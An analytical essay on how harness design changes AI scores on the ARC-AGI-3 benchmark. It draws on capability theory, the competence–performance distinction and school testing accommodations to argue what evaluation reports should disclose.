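OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had finished much longer commercial games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two researchers blamed the harness. They wrote that it discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh on every move. They ran the model on the 25 public games with two settings changed. The model kept its reasoning between moves, and in a process OpenAI calls compaction, a summary replaced the old turns that the official harness would have deleted. The score on those games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. ChatGPT already used both settings.

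In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two ways on its semi-private games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

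| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in each column, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels, though most people compared them directly. At the same effort level, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. The higher score also cost less to achieve, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

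Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its reply, which the harness keeps. If so, this is further evidence that discarding reasoning lowers scores. But the adapter also raised the score by more than 60 points when reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the gain can't come from preserving it, so compaction probably matters a good deal too. Neither organisation has published a score for preserved reasoning or compaction alone.

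Using the adapter at max effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It now plans to publish scores from both the Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter, which it uses to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

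TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with that score.

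TNW also complained, less convincingly, that an assembled system had scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model. As TNW says, any developer can use the features in the adapter, so OpenAI sells those too. The 62.7 per cent score also came from an assembled system, though one with fewer parts.

### Help built for the test

The two settings contain no information about the games, but a harness can contain a great deal. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, with no contribution from the model.

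François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July results by distinguishing between these kinds of help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this was fine if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

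Other harnesses fall somewhere between these. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model write code to search its own record of past moves. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without it. The foundation concluded that engineered harnesses don't help with games their builders haven't seen. Its own example doesn't quite support this. By its account, the builders had worked on three other games and had no access to the rest, so the harness seems to have helped with one unfamiliar game and not with another.

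Astra has also played in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it run its own programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, and shouldn't be compared directly with human results, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is fair, but the same argument applies to comparisons using the Standard harness. The human testers could remember their reasoning from the previous move, while Astra could do so only if it had written that reasoning down.

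### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output, without assuming that models literally try to do things.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question would fail this check. Its correct answer is no evidence that it can add, because it wasn't attempting addition.

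A model that refuses to play a game hasn't tried to win it, so an evaluator should leave that run out when judging whether the model can win. If the model tried and failed, the evaluator should vary what Harding and Sharadin call the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of these conditions.

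On this account, Astra's failures in the Standard harness don't show that it can't play those games, since it succeeds when it keeps its reasoning and a summary of earlier turns. But a model gets no credit for the replay harness's moves. The harness would still make the same moves if someone changed the rules of a game, so the model's attempt to win doesn't explain them. The test of authorship for facilitated communication gives the same result, because the moves depend on what the harness contains rather than on what the model knows.

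Harding and Sharadin write only about models, but by their definition a woman whose speech implant is off keeps the capability to speak, because her attempts would succeed if it were on. They describe a similar case in which a model can still produce harmful answers, but the model with its filter can't give them because the filter blocks every one.

Deciding what counts as a background condition is difficult. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat everything else as background. But they consider this largely a convention, and say that very complex software around a model is better seen as making a *new* model. Keeping the model's reasoning probably isn't complex enough for that, but a harness full of handwritten strategies might be. They give no exact dividing line, so the result depends partly on the chosen frame, as verdicts about agency do.

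Evaluators also can't test a model under every set of conditions. One success can establish a capability, but a model that has failed under twenty sets of conditions might still succeed under the next. Doctors face the same problem with patients who can follow instructions only in ways that a bedside examination doesn't detect.

Firestone drew attention to this problem in 2020, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, by applying a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Babies, for example, seem to know something about falling, because they stare for longer, as if surprised, at puppet shows in which an object floats in mid-air. They still drop their toys, apparently because they can't control their hands well.

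Accommodating a limitation doesn't always uncover a hidden ability. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Psychologists therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases, but not the grammar that lets people build complex sentences. Firestone regards this as better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak is, because the experimenters had removed an obvious obstacle.

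Astra's failures in the Standard harness look more like the baby's dropped toys. Opus 4.6 failed at one game with both harnesses, and that failure looks a little more like Nim's, though the comparison is weak because the Duke harness was only one way of helping the model.

Firestone also suggests that a fair comparison can put machine-like limits on people. For ARC-AGI-3, strangers might take turns playing one game. Each person would read the notes left by the others, look at the recent grids, make one move, add a note and leave. If they did far worse than one person playing alone, the Standard harness would be measuring both how well a player learns a game and how well it copes with losing its train of thought.

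### Fair help in school examinations

Examiners' reasons for giving disabled candidates help are also useful for deciding how to evaluate models. A testing accommodation changes how someone takes a test without changing its content, for example by allowing extra time or a separate room. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2025) explains that an appropriate accommodation reduces "construct-irrelevant variance", differences in scores caused by something the test isn't supposed to measure. If a blind student gets no marks on a printed mathematics paper because she can't see it, her score doesn't measure her mathematical ability.

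Lovett teaches five questions that S. E. Phillips proposed in 1994 for deciding whether an accommodation is appropriate. They include whether the change would alter the skill being tested, whether candidates without a disability would benefit from it, and whether the candidate could adapt to the ordinary conditions. A yes to any of these counts against the accommodation.

The interaction hypothesis predicts that a fair accommodation will raise only the scores of people who face the obstacle it removes. Researchers in Texas tested this by randomly assigning children aged about nine, some with dyslexia and some who read normally, to take a reading test with or without help. Those who got help took the test in two sessions and had the proper nouns and questions read aloud to them. Only the children with dyslexia benefited, and their odds of passing rose sevenfold.

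The overall evidence is more mixed. The National Academies committee for *Keeping Score for All* (2004) commissioned Stephen Sireci and colleagues to review the research. In the version they published in 2005, they concluded that the hypothesis needed qualifying because extra time tended to help students with and without disabilities, although those with disabilities gained more. Researchers call this larger gain a "differential boost", and some accept it as sufficient evidence that an accommodation is fair. Sireci and colleagues suggested that many tests don't give anyone enough time.

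Some help makes little difference to scores. Digital Promise's *Rethinking Testing Accommodations to Effectively Support Learners* describes a study of more than 2,700 students with disabilities who took a national mathematics test. Those who had both breaks and extra time were more engaged, but they didn't perform better. The study wasn't an experiment, so the students who got more help may have needed it more.

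Whether help is fair also depends on the purpose of the test. According to a summary of Sireci's work for the NAGB, the board that oversees America's national school tests, extra time may be appropriate in a reading test that isn't meant to measure speed. Reading the test aloud probably changes what it measures, so examiners shouldn't combine those scores with ordinary ones. The children in Texas, by contrast, still had to read the passages themselves.

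### A screen reader, a calculator and a memory tool

Suppose a mathematics test and an arithmetic test produce these average scores, which are invented:

| | Candidates who face the obstacle | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test, on paper | 20% | 70% |
| With a screen reader | 70% | 70% |
| Arithmetic test, by hand | 40% | 75% |
| With a calculator | 95% | 97% |

The screen reader, which is software that reads text aloud, gives blind candidates access to the questions but doesn't answer them. It doesn't help candidates who could already read the paper. It is a fair accommodation, and the results fit the interaction hypothesis.

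The calculator does the arithmetic that the test is meant to measure. Everyone's score rises, so the calculator fails the strict form of the interaction hypothesis. But the weaker candidates gain 55 points and the others only 22, partly because people who start at 75 per cent have less room to improve. Someone who looked only for a differential boost would wrongly approve the calculator. Judging it also requires deciding what the test is for, since the same calculator might be fair in a physics test.

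A memory tool in a planning test is harder to judge. Candidates might have to plan a delivery route for 12 parcels, for example. A list of the addresses is like the screen reader if the examiner is testing whether they can find a short route, but like the calculator if the examiner is testing whether they can keep a changing plan in mind. A tool that also suggested the next stop would be doing the planning in either case.

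The education researchers were writing about students, so applying their theory to AI is an inference. The theory helps explain the disagreement over Astra, because the foundation has described the skills in ARC-AGI-3 in different ways. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from that January, lists memory among the capabilities the test would require. The paper that accompanied the test a few months later lists exploration, modelling, setting goals, and making and carrying out plans, but not memory. The adapter supplies part of what the test is meant to measure if memory is one of the skills; otherwise, the Standard harness puts an irrelevant obstacle in the model's way.

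Some memory is surely part of learning a game, because a player who forgets every discovery hasn't learned anything. But it seems wrong to count reasoning the model has just produced as outside help. Letting the model keep it is more like not interrupting an exam candidate than like giving her a calculator. Compaction is a harder case, because it spares the model some of the work of deciding what to write down. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count part of that work as intelligence, since their definition of AGI lists storing new long-term memories as one of ten abilities.

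Researchers could test the interaction hypothesis by comparing models that reason privately with models that do all their reasoning in their replies. The Standard harness already keeps the second kind of model's recent reasoning, so keeping private reasoning should help only the first kind. Researchers could also give some human players a notepad. If the notepad greatly improved their scores, the games would depend heavily on memory even for players who already have a memory of their own.

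### What a test report should state

A report of an agency test should begin by saying which system took the test. "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent" leaves out the parts that made the difference. The report should list what the harness kept, deleted and summarised, which tools the model could use, and how much it could spend. It should also say what human help went into the harness, especially from anyone who had seen the test. These facts differ a good deal among the ARC-AGI-3 results:

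| | What the model had | Human help specific to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, Standard harness | Notes it chose to keep | None intended |
| Astra, Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning and compaction | None intended |
| Astra, PRO-LONG | Notes, and programs it wrote itself | Harness from an early testing partner |
| Opus 4.6, Duke harness | Code to search its past moves | Harness designed around three of the games |
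| Any model, replay harness | A list of winning moves | People had already won the games |

The report should also say whether it claims to measure a system's capacity or the exercise of that capacity. Astra's score of 62.7 per cent measures what it did under certain conditions. The claim that it *can't* do better is about capacity, and the adapter result refutes it. A high score can mislead too, because a system that succeeds with a harness in a laboratory may lack the means to succeed in a customer's office where the harness isn't available.

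People assessing risk have good reason to consider the combined system. If a model and its tools can break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers the same harm whichever part supplied the skill. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do *using* it, and point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that couldn't create it alone. They add that evaluators may worry about a harmful capability if the model displays it even once, whereas a useful capability needs to be reliable. A risk assessor should therefore test a model with the best harness available, and allow for the possibility that someone will build a better one after the model is released. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

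Judging Opus 5's intelligence requires knowing how much of that improvement came from Nvidia's engineers. If the harness mostly let the model remember and use what it had already worked out, the higher score is better evidence of its intelligence than the lower one. If the engineers supplied strategies for the games, part of the score is due to their work. In either case, a risk assessor would conclude that an unchanged model had become much more capable.
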